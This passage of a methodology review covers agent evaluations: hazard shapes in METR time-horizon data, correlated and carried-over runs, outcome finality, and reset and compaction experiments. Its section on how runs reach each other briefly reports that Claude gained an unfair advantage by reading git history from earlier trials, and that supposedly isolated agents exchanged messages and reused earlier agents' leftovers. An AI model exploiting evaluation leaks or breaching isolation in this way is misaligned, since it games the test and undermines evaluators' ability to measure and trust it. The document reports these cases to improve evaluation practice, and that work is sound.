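Repeated runs provide information that the success curve does not. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.9² = 0.81 if the task is easy and 0.5² = 0.25 if it is hard. The average is 0.53, which is also the success rate of a single run at two hours, because with constant hazards two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

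Zhao extends this to hazards that rise or fall. Suppose a task's success probability is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^{k}}$$

where Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. As with κ, the hazard is constant when k is 1 and rises when k is larger. Two independent runs of the task both succeed with probability

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^{k}}$$

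The last expression is the success probability of a single run on a task of the same difficulty Z but of length 2^(1/k) t. If tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties, averaging over Z gives

$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}2(t) = \mathrm{pass@}1\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

If the hazard rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single run reaches the combined risk of two one-hour runs in less than two hours. If the hazard falls, reaching that risk takes more than two hours.

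Zhao illustrates this with an agent whose curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8). Three different hazard shapes can produce this curve, given suitable mixes of difficulty. Replacing t with 2^(1/k) h gives pass^2 at length h, which is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

| k | Hazard within a task | Length of a single run with the same risk as two runs of length h | pass@1 at h | pass^2 at h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.38h | 0.50 | 0.33 |
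| 1 | Constant | 2h | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Rises | 1.41h | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Pass^2 is highest for the rising hazard because tasks must then differ more in difficulty to produce the same gentle curve. When tasks differ more, two runs of the same task have the same outcome more often. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation between tasks, is 0.33, 0.46 and 0.72 in the three cases.

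### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this idea to both of METR's releases by fitting METR's curve to pass@1, then sliding the same curve towards shorter tasks until it fitted pass^2. The distance the curve moves, measured in doublings of human time, estimates 1/k. A constant hazard gives exactly one doubling, a falling hazard more than one, and a rising hazard less than one.

Zhao is the sole author of this preprint and states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The central formula takes only two lines to verify, as shown above. The estimates are harder to check, even with the public code, because they depend on many choices about the data.

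TH1.0 (170 tasks) and TH1.1 (228 tasks) share 155 tasks, so agreement between the releases isn't independent confirmation. Zhao calculated 95% intervals for 1/k by resampling whole families of similar tasks. No model had an interval entirely above 1, which would indicate a falling hazard, in any of the analyses Zhao counts as formal evidence. As Zhao points out, failing to detect a falling hazard doesn't show that hazards are not falling.

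For the leading models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. The result depends heavily on which tasks and runs are included:

| Tasks and runs included | Intervals below 1, TH1.0 | Intervals below 1, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
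| All tasks, weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tasks of at most 240 minutes | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not enough data | 0 of 6 |

In TH1.1, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated ones. The smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates of 1/k also change. Across all 20 TH1.1 models, the median 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks and 0.78 with only the tasks that have measured times. For the 13 models with enough tasks that have estimated times, the median on those tasks is 0.98, which is a nearly constant hazard.

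The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 is 0.27 in TH1.0 and 0.46 in TH1.1, or k of about 3.7 and 2.2. Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals, so a few could fall below 1 by chance.

In TH1.0, the fitted β is above 1 for o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11), which in Zhao's model is possible only if the hazard rises. This part of the result therefore doesn't depend on repeated runs. Repeated runs matter more for the other three leading models in TH1.0 and for most of the leading models in TH1.1.

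Zhao also mentions an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average across models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The result of this different calculation also indicates more agreement between runs than constant hazards would produce, but it adds little independent support because it uses the same METR data.

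### Whether the runs were independent

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty is the only thing its runs have in common. If runs launched together also share a server problem, they will tend to fail together. Pass^2 will then be too high, and a constant hazard can look like a rising one.

To check whether shared conditions affect success, Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time, starting a new batch after any gap of an hour. If shared conditions matter, two runs from the same batch should both succeed more often than two runs from different batches. Across all models, Zhao found no clear difference. The extra correlation within batches was 0.01 in TH1.0 and −0.04 in TH1.1, and both intervals included zero.

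For the leading models alone, the test was conclusive only in TH1.1. The 95% interval there put the extra correlation at 0.07 or less, and changing any of these models' estimates to a constant hazard would have required at least 0.26. The test was inconclusive in TH1.0 because the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.82, which includes the 0.57 that would have been enough for one model.

Zhao therefore relies on pairs from different batches for TH1.0, where all five intervals stay below 1. These pairs can still be correlated if a problem affected several batches. In TH1.1, only five leading models had enough cross-batch pairs, and the intervals for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 extend above 1.

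### Whether difficulty is unrelated to length

The mix of difficulties also has to be the same at every length, because the formula compares pass^2 on shorter tasks with pass@1 on longer ones. In one of Zhao's invented examples, the proportions of two kinds of task change with length, and the formula gives 0.70 for 1/k when the true value is 0.5. In another example with the same true value, it gives 0.32. The mix can also change if evaluators rerun difficult long tasks more often than others, or drop tasks that every model solves.

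METR's data probably violate this assumption to some extent. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no timed human completions, so the share of tasks with estimated times rises with task length. If those tasks also differ in difficulty, combining them with the timed tasks could make 1/k look too small. This would fit the fact that the TH1.1 result disappears within each group. Zhao names the changing mix as a possible explanation but hasn't established it.

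Errors in the human times are another possible explanation. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three. Random errors of the usual kind inflate 1/k, so they may hide a rising hazard among the tasks with estimated times. They don't easily explain the result for the timed tasks, though. Those tasks have more accurate times, so excluding the tasks with estimated times should have lowered 1/k, but the median rose.

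Evidence about the direction of the hazard doesn't depend on the exact formula with k. If the average hazard never rises with length, doubling a task's length at most doubles the total risk. One run must then be at least twice as long to match the total risk of two runs at the original length, so a distance reliably below one doubling is evidence that the average hazard does rise.

This argument still depends on METR's logistic curve describing pass@1 correctly. Nguyen and Fithian found that a more flexible curve predicts held-out results better, mainly because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. The leading models' horizons are well above that range, so the logistic curve's poor fit there may affect their results less. When Zhao replaced the logistic curve with one constrained only to fall as task length increases, every interval included 1, so Zhao could no longer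 distinguish a rising hazard from a constant one.

### Whether a long task is a short one continued

Even a perfect estimate of k would describe what happens during a run only if the first hour of a two-hour task were like a complete one-hour task. METR's data can't test that assumption because METR never observes the same task at two lengths.

Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing at every step, but a task that takes a person twice as long takes the agent four times as many steps. Its accumulated risk grows with the square of human time, so Zhao's method would give k = 2 and suggest a rising hazard. That rise would come entirely from the conversion of human time into steps, since the risk per step stays constant.

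A longer task may also be harder from the start, for example because it requires a better initial design. In Nguyen and Fithian's results, agents' success rates barely change across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. A more natural explanation is that these tasks are about equally difficult for the agents, rather than that agents run almost no risk of failure between the second and thirtieth minute. This is a reason for caution about treating human time as progress through a run.

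Zhao proposes separating these possibilities by observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. An evaluator could take one long programming job and score the result a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the end. If 80 of 100 runs are still sound after a quarter of the steps, a constant hazard predicts about 64 at the halfway point and 41 at the end. Because every run involves the same task, differences between tasks can't explain a departure from these numbers.

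Mittal's data come close to this design. In one task, the agent has to follow a hidden chain of nodes, and each node reveals the next only when the agent inspects it, so a 16-node chain begins just like an 8-node chain. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-node chains. With a constant hazard, it would have succeeded on 76% of 16-node chains, but it succeeded on 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with a prediction of 45%.

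These results suggest that the risk of failure rises during a run for some models on this task, but they are noisy. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 nodes (33%) than at 8 (13%), which shouldn't happen if length only adds opportunities to fail. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. A constant hazard could equally explain the drop. The hazard concerns only runs that haven't yet failed, whereas average accuracy also includes runs that have. Since agents in this study rarely recovered from an error, accuracy would fall as failed runs accumulated, even if the remaining runs were no more likely to fail than before.

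Even on the same task, some runs are riskier than others because they start with a worse decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish the hazard given a particular run's history from the average hazard over all surviving runs. The average can fall as the runs with worse starts fail and drop out, just as it does when hard tasks drop out.

Differences between runs and tasks can also make one error appear to cause another. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made later attempts more likely to fail, or the edits that fail once may be the harder ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires inserting artificial errors, as Sinha and colleagues did.

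## When separate runs are not separate

Zhao's comparison of repeated runs with longer single runs assumes that the repeated runs are independent, as do the simple formulas for pass@k and pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* therefore advises evaluators to estimate pass@1 from several independent runs of each task. But starting an agent several times doesn't guarantee independence. Carry-over can occur when a run leaves behind a file or a changed account that affects a later run. Runs can also fail together because of a shared condition, such as an outage at the model provider, even if none affects another.

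### What correlated outcomes do to the scores

Suppose two runs of a task each succeed with probability p, and their outcomes have correlation ρ. Both succeed with probability

$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}2 = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a pass@1 of 0.6, pass^2 is 0.36 if the runs are independent and 0.43 if their correlation is 0.3. In the earlier examples, pass^2 exceeded the square of pass@1 because some tasks were harder than others. Here there is only one task, so the excess comes from how the evaluator ran it.

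An outage can produce exactly this correlation. Suppose an agent succeeds 72% of the time when the provider's servers work and always fails during an outage, and one launch in six hits an outage. Its overall success rate is 0.72 × 5/6 = 0.60. Runs launched far apart in time are independent, but runs launched together all fail if there is an outage.

| Score | Runs launched at separate times | Runs launched together |
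|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^2 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| pass^8 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Launching the runs together makes the agent look more dependable on pass^k and less capable on pass@k. Both columns are correct, but they apply to different situations, so it is a mistake to measure one and report it as the other. Two customers who write to the agent at the same moment will both get good service with probability 0.43, compared with 0.36 for two who write on different days.

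Correlation also makes the estimates less precise. Eight runs with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much information on a task's success rate as 2.6 independent runs, by the formula for effective sample size. Adding tasks won't help if the whole benchmark runs within the same hour, because the measured success rate will still be near 72% or exactly 0, never near the true 60%.

Carry-over between runs can raise or lower scores. Suppose the task is to book a flight with one seat left, and the harness doesn't release the seat afterwards. Once a run has booked it, every later run must fail, so pass^2 is 0. Pass@1 also falls. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time when the seat is free, the second of two runs succeeds only 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and the average over both runs is 42%. A leftover file that contains the answer would instead raise both scores. An evaluator can average out the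 effect of an outage by running the agent on enough separate occasions, but more runs in the same uncleaned environment only add biased results.

### Shared conditions

Outages and crashes are common enough to matter. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and filtered out roughly 27% of the original runs because they ended in infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes and interruptions at the model provider. Not every evaluation removes such runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agent benchmarks on common software, reports infrastructure failures that the evaluation software counted as wrong answers.

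Removing such runs leaves too many short ones in the sample if outages hit long runs more often. *EdgeBench* (2026), whose runs can last 12 hours or more, recorded far more service interruptions for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Counting these interruptions as failures makes the measured hazard rise late in the run, even if the agent works as well as ever. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids both errors, but only if interruptions are unrelated to how well the run was going.

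*EdgeBench* treats interruptions as a legitimate part of the test, because an agent that works for hours in a real company will meet them too. That is reasonable for someone choosing a service, but less helpful for someone comparing two models, because the difference in scores may come from one provider having more interruptions than usual that week.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek's R1 under the old endpoint name on the day the new version was released. If an evaluator did half of the runs before the switch and half after, the difference between the halves would look like inconsistency in a single agent.

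Memory limits can make separate runs fail for the same reason. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than under strict limits. On one task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it has not measured the effect.

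Whether trials that fail because of the same limit are independent depends on what the score is meant to describe. Anthropic's general guide to evaluations says they are not independent. This is true if the score is supposed to hold for other machines, because all the runs share one arbitrary choice of limit, and repeating them can't show how much that choice mattered. But if the agent will always work with, say, two gigabytes of memory, that limit is part of the task, and runs under it can be independent.

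### Runs that are nearly copies

The same reasoning applies to sampling settings that make a model almost deterministic. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on 150 short function-calling tasks at a temperature of 0. No more than 2.7% of the tasks switched between success and failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79% of the tasks in all ten runs, and its average success rate was 80%. Because the ten runs were close to copies of one another, a pass^10 of 79% is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

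The researchers then altered the request without changing its meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy hardly changed, but different tasks succeeded. They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This ratio is misleading because the figure for reruns measures changes in the average over all 150 tasks, where most of the variation cancels out, while the figure for rewording measures changes on individual tasks.

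The published correlations and standard deviations allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Tasks on which two reruns disagree | Tasks on which two wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | about 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1% | about 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.2% | about 3.4% |

Rewording therefore mattered for two of the three models, though much less than the paper suggests, and made no clear difference for the third. Rewording is still an easy way to learn something that reruns at a temperature of 0 can't show. Long runs seem far less repeatable than single function calls, since Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency on longer tasks even at a temperature of 0.

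### How one run reaches another

The most obvious way for one run to affect another is through files it leaves behind. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of code changes) from previous trials.

Public benchmarks differ in how many ways they let one run affect another. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), τ-bench's retail tasks load fresh data for every run. Some tools for WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, use shared accounts and applications, so even runs with separate browsers connect to the same database. In the scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, one attempt could overwrite another's files in a shared workspace. The possibility of such interference doesn't show that it changed any published score.

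Agents with internet access can leave traces that evaluators don't control. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's observation that some commercial websites turn search queries into lasting public pages. Over many runs of a web-research test, these pages accumulate fragments of earlier agents' searches, which later agents may find.

Two reports from August 2026 describe serious cases. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that agents in later test runs found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

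### Outcome finality and cross-unit separation

An operation that is still unfinished when a run stops may change the result after the evaluator has scored it, and may also change the environment of the next run. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) defines a condition that rules out each problem. Outcome finality holds when nothing that happens later can change the outcome the score is supposed to measure. Cross-unit separation holds when no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

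Runs can be separate without having final outcomes, and vice versa. Suppose a support agent requests a refund, and the payment system processes requests overnight. If the evaluator waits until morning to score the run, the outcome is final. But if the next run uses the same customer account, the agent will find an order that has already been refunded, so the runs aren't separate. Now suppose every run has its own copy of the account and the payment system, but the evaluator scores the run as soon as the agent submits its request. The runs are separate, but the outcome isn't final because the payment system may still reject the refund overnight.

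When a result becomes final depends on what is being scored. Whether the agent submitted a refund request is settled as soon as the run stops, but whether the customer received the money within 24 hours can take a day to settle. If the task is to succeed within 30 actions, an agent that hasn't succeeded by then has failed. If the evaluator only stopped watching after 30 actions, work that the agent started may still succeed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 11.8% of the timed-out Terminal-Bench runs it graded were passes, because the grader checks whatever state the agent left behind. Such a pass is final only if no leftover process can still change that state.

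Separate runs can still share circumstances that affect their results. Casheekar and Tangirala limit separation to effects that one run has on another, and they state that other sources of correlation may remain. Two runs in perfectly isolated containers can therefore meet both conditions and still fail together in an outage. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for reading pass^k as the chance that k independent runs all succeed.

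### A replay with fixed actions

Casheekar and Tangirala removed the model from the experiment to show that the evaluator's choices alone can change a score. They replayed fixed tool calls that sent write requests to a local service. The service confirmed each request immediately but applied the write 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. They ran 50 trials at each delay.

Scoring each run as soon as it stopped counted only the 50 writes without a delay as successes. Waiting for every write to finish before scoring gave 200 successes out of 200. A third method cancelled any pending write and confirmed the cancellation before scoring, which again gave 50 successes. The other 150 writes really had failed under this third method, whereas immediate scoring recorded them as failures when they were about to succeed.

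The test of cross-unit separation used replayed pairs of runs. Run A requested a write, and run B then began with a fresh task and put its own starting value in the service. B counted as successful if that value was still there at the end.

| Treatment of the service | Pairs in which run A changed run B |
|---|---|
| Both runs share its state | 150 of 200 |
| Each run has a separate namespace | 0 of 200 |
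| Verified reset before B | 0 of 200 |
| A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| Shared state, but B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

Here, a namespace gives each run's values their own storage key. The 50 unaffected pairs under shared state were the ones without a delay, where B's starting value replaced A's finished write. In the other 150, A's write arrived late and replaced B's value.

If the researchers had restored the service while A's write was still pending, the write could have arrived afterwards and undone the reset. Their verified reset therefore waited for A's write to finish, restored B's starting value, and checked that the value was correct before B began.

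The replay shows that identical actions can earn a success rate of 25% or 100%, depending on when the evaluator scores them, and that a fresh task doesn't protect a run from a service that keeps its old state. It doesn't measure how often carry-over happens in practice. Carry-over appeared in 150 of the 200 pairs because three of the four delays were long enough to cause it, and the repetitions confirm that the set-up worked as designed.

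### What public protocols document

Casheekar and Tangirala also checked whether the public documentation of ten agent evaluations would let a reader judge the two conditions.

| Topic | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling of unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for scoring runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

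Most of the documents describe a reset, but six don't explain what happens to unfinished operations. In RE-Bench, for example, agents can start long computations in the background, and the reviewed sources don't explain what happens to them when the time budget runs out. This isn't an issue for τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because every change is a function call that finishes before the agent continues.

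Only SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentCanary provide explicit evidence for treating runs as separate. The other seven describe some form of reset but don't fully explain what it restores or how anyone checks it. OSWorld, which tests agents on a full desktop computer, returns its virtual machine to a saved state before each task, but the documents don't cover services outside the machine.

These counts describe documentation, and an evaluation with thin documentation may still have good safeguards in its code. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover different ways effects can outlast a run, so the proportions don't apply to agent benchmarks in general. One person classified all the cases, and no second person checked the classifications.

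### Remedies

**Isolation** has to cover accounts, caches, outside services and leftover processes, as well as files, to close the routes between runs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the scoring environment uses the same network address as the agent's environment, so a background process left by the agent could have reached the scoring. The benchmark therefore halts the agent's container before it starts the scoring environment. Isolation doesn't remove shared conditions, because isolated runs still depend on the same model service.

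**Verifying the reset** matters because a reset can fail or happen at the wrong time. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and carries out the correct solution to get the expected result, but never restores the state the agent left. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it reads the agent's result beforehand. Chen's harness scored the runs again afterwards, so it graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. It reported a 94.3% success rate over 4,320 runs, but replaying the recorded actions on a clean database gave 65.5%. The correction lowered individual agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

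Some simple checks would catch such errors. Chen recommends testing that scoring leaves the environment unchanged, that scoring a run twice gives the same verdict, and that verdicts don't depend on the order in which runs are scored. A run that did nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass.

**Varying the order** can reveal carry-over that nobody thought to look for, as in the replay, where the effect vanished when B ran before A. With repeated runs of one task, an evaluator can compare early runs with late ones. A difference may come from carry-over or from a shared condition that changed in the meantime, so it helps to shuffle the tasks and repeat the sequence on several days. Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out noise from the infrastructure. Varying the order can't detect messages between simultaneous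 runs.

**Modelling the dependence** makes sense when evaluators can't remove it. They can compare runs from the same batch with runs from different batches, as Zhao did with METR's data. To estimate a margin of error, they can resample whole batches instead of single runs. This requires a fair number of batches, because 800 runs from two afternoons sample the conditions only twice.

**Counting connected runs as one unit** is the fallback when the connection is too complicated to model, and the natural choice when an evaluator lets memory persist on purpose. In the replay, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. This didn't remove any effect of A on B, but the evaluator no longer counted the two runs in a pair as separate evidence.

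Counting groups instead of runs can greatly weaken the conclusion. In the earlier example, 250 independent runs without a failure supported the claim that at most about 1.2% of such runs fail. If those runs came in 25 groups of ten that shared an account, the evaluator has only 25 units and can conclude only that at most about 11% of such groups contain a failure. That result may be what a company needs if its agent will also handle ten linked jobs in a row, but it doesn't give the company a pass^10 for runs that each start clean.

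## Resets, memory and context compaction as experimental variables

Accidental carry-over is a nuisance, but an evaluator can also produce it on purpose to learn what an agent's later behaviour depends on. At any boundary, the harness can keep or clear four things: the context, any written memory (such as notes in a file), the environment, and the remaining budget of actions, tokens or time. A "fresh run" should reset all four, but many procedures reset only some.

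| Procedure | Context | Written memory | Environment | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fresh run | Cleared | Cleared | Restored | Full |
| Retry with notes | Cleared | Kept | Restored | Full for this attempt, but one attempt fewer remains |
| Compaction | Replaced by a summary | Kept | Kept | Keeps running down |
| Handoff to a new session | Cleared, then started with a handoff document | Kept | Kept | Depends on the harness |

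Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, varied some of these parts separately. They took tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three, stopped one successful run partway, and let the agent continue without its history. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed from that point. On coding tasks, it succeeded this often:

| Point where the history ends | Original code, no summary | Partly changed code, no summary | Partly changed code and a summary |
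|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% of the run | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% of the run | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The 15.6% success rate is low given that the agent had solved every one of these tasks three times from the same original code. The likely reason is that only a quarter of the action budget remained. Keeping the changed code raised success to 71.9%, even though the agent received no account of the earlier work. Providing a summary added another 14 points at that stage but nothing at the 25% mark. The last column averages over twelve models that each wrote a summary. Each row covers different tasks, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

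The environment helps an agent less when its progress consists of facts it has read. On web-search tasks, success with a summary fell from 52.9% at the earliest point to 34.6% at the latest.

### Compaction, handoffs and persistent memory

Compaction starts when the context reaches a set size, usually 90–95% of the model's limit (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). The harness asks the model to summarise the work so far, and the agent continues in a new context built around that summary. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents with compaction, the new context also keeps the task instruction and the last few steps word for word. The next compaction summarises the previous summary and the steps since, so a fact that drops out of the context is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

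Describing an experimental condition only as "with compaction" is incomplete, because harnesses differ in what they keep. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaces everything except the system prompt, including the user's original task description. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps the most recent user messages, and Claude Code trims old tool results before summarizing, as *CTXAgent* (2026) describes. Codex also places the initial context differently depending on whether it compacts before a user's turn or in the middle of one, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

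A **handoff** ends one session and starts another. The old agent writes down the state of the work and the next steps, the harness clears the context, and a new agent starts from that document. An Anthropic engineer contrasts this with compaction, where the same agent continues with a shortened history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this "context anxiety" well enough, but full resets did.

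**Persistent memory** can outlast the whole job. The agent or the harness stores notes after a session, and the harness selects some of them to add to the context at the start of a later session. This can fail because a useful fact was never stored, or because it was stored but not selected.

### Whether the run has ended

None of these three procedures settles where a run stops. The evaluator has to decide, and the right decision depends on the claim.

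When the claim being tested is that an agent can finish a week-long programming job, one run covers the whole job, and compactions and handoffs are part of the agent being tested. Suppose the job takes five sessions, and each session succeeds 90% of the time if the earlier ones succeeded. The agent then finishes 59% of jobs (0.9⁵), but an evaluator who counts each session as a run would report a 90% success rate.

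Compaction matters much more if the claim is that a long visible history makes agents less accurate. An agent at step 400 that compacted its context at step 380 has a short visible history, so grouping its answers by step number would hide the effect. The evaluator should instead count steps since the last compaction.

Sessions linked by a handoff or a shared memory don't count as separate runs in a claim about pass^k, no matter how thoroughly the harness cleared the context.

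A run can continue after its software process ends. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the event log outside both the model's context and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. For almost any claim about the agent, the work before and after the crash belongs to the same run.

### A four-arm experiment

Developers often test resets by comparing agents with and without them. That comparison mixes at least three effects, because a reset removes the agent's past errors from view, shortens the history, and may lose information the agent needs. An experiment with four arms can separate these effects.

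Suppose an agent has to assign 300 invoices to the right accounts. The invoices are read-only, and the answers go into a log the agent cannot open, so a mistake changes the agent's history but not its environment. The evaluator shuffles the invoices for each run, so they are equally hard on average at every position. All arms have the same invoice orders and the same number of actions per invoice.

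- **A:** one continuous run with the agent's own history.
- **B:** one continuous run in which the harness corrects each past error in the history.
- **C:** a reset every 50 invoices, after which the agent gets a correct summary.
- **D:** the same resets, but with the agent's own summary.

Arms A, C and D are identical until the first reset, so the evaluator compares accuracy on invoices 51 to 300. Here are invented results for two agents, X and Y:

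| Arm | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| A: own history | 80% | 88% |
| B: corrected history | 88% | 88% |
| C: resets, correct summary | 93% | 95% |
| D: resets, own summary | 90% | 88% |

The difference between A and B estimates the effect of visible past errors, which lower X's score by 8 points and leave Y's unchanged. The difference between B and C estimates the effect of a long history, which lowers X's score by 5 points and Y's by 7. The difference between C and D estimates the loss from the agent's own handoff, which is 3 points for X and 7 for Y.

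A developer who compared only A with D would conclude that resets help X by 10 points and do nothing for Y. The conclusion about Y would be a serious mistake, because resets would help Y by 7 points if its summaries were better.

In arm B, the agent sees text it would not have written, such as a correct answer at the end of reasoning that leads to a different one, and this confounds the comparison with arm A. It would be better to replace the whole passage with one the same agent wrote when it got that invoice right in another run. Replacing some correct passages in the same way would show whether the editing itself has an effect. The comparison also has little power for a very accurate agent. An agent with 99% accuracy makes only about three errors in 300 invoices, so a tie between A and B wouldn't show that errors are harmless. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the error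 rate themselves.

The comparison between B and C is the hardest to interpret. C may do worse even if length is harmless, because a correct summary can still omit something useful, such as the worked examples in earlier invoices. C may also do better because the summary reminds the agent of the accounting rules just when it needs them. Adding the same summary to B at the same points rules out the reminder as an explanation. Replacing the old invoices with equally long filler would help separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, although Serval found that filler can itself cause errors.

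B and C also differ in the errors the agent sees. The harness corrects every past error in B, but in C the agent's mistakes since the last reset stay visible. For an agent like X, which is sensitive to its own errors, this difference makes a long history look less harmful than it is. The evaluator can check for this by scoring only the first few invoices after each reset, when C's context contains hardly any errors.

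When comparing C with D, the correct summary should be about as long as the agent's own and contain only facts the agent had already seen. Otherwise the evaluator is partly measuring the benefit of extra information.

The budget can distort comparisons between continuous runs and resets. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested compaction with 200 sessions in each condition. When there was no time limit, 115 sessions with compaction submitted an answer, compared with 96 sessions without it. However, each compaction took a median of 161 seconds, and the advantage disappeared under a time limit. Displaying a token count could also affect the conditions differently if the agent stops early because space appears to be running out.

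As in any tracking design, the evaluator should calculate the margin of error from whole runs. The results also apply only to the model tested. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to work with compaction and write better summaries, and its score on SWE-bench Verified with compaction rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. Anthropic used resets to prevent early stopping, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, and *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" from then on. Anthropic is describing its own products and gives no counts of runs, but its experience is still a good reason to repeat the experiment for each new model.

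### Effects on accuracy

Published experiments cover parts of this design. Sinha and colleagues' artificial histories correspond roughly to the comparison between A and B. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier work on length in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as contexts grew, even though they still contained all the relevant information. Most of the new work concerns the summary.

Chen and colleagues compared how well twelve models summarize a task's history for an agent that then continues the task. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the history. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, wrote the summaries. The models can be compared fairly because the starting point, agent and budget were the same for each.

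The fall from the 100% success rate in the screening runs overstates the damage, though. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time passes all three screening runs about half the time, and would then fail one continuation in five even with its full history. It might also need more actions than the original run used. A better baseline would be a continuation with the full history and the same budget.

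Salle and colleagues found much less damage from compaction in conditions closer to ordinary use. They had agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction when replicating papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

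With only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each, these experiments could easily miss a moderate effect. Salle and colleagues also point out that the agents' work stays on disk, where they can reread it. This is consistent with the coding results in *CompAct-Bench*, and it means that a benchmark of this kind provides little evidence about work whose results exist only in the conversation.

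### Effects on instructions

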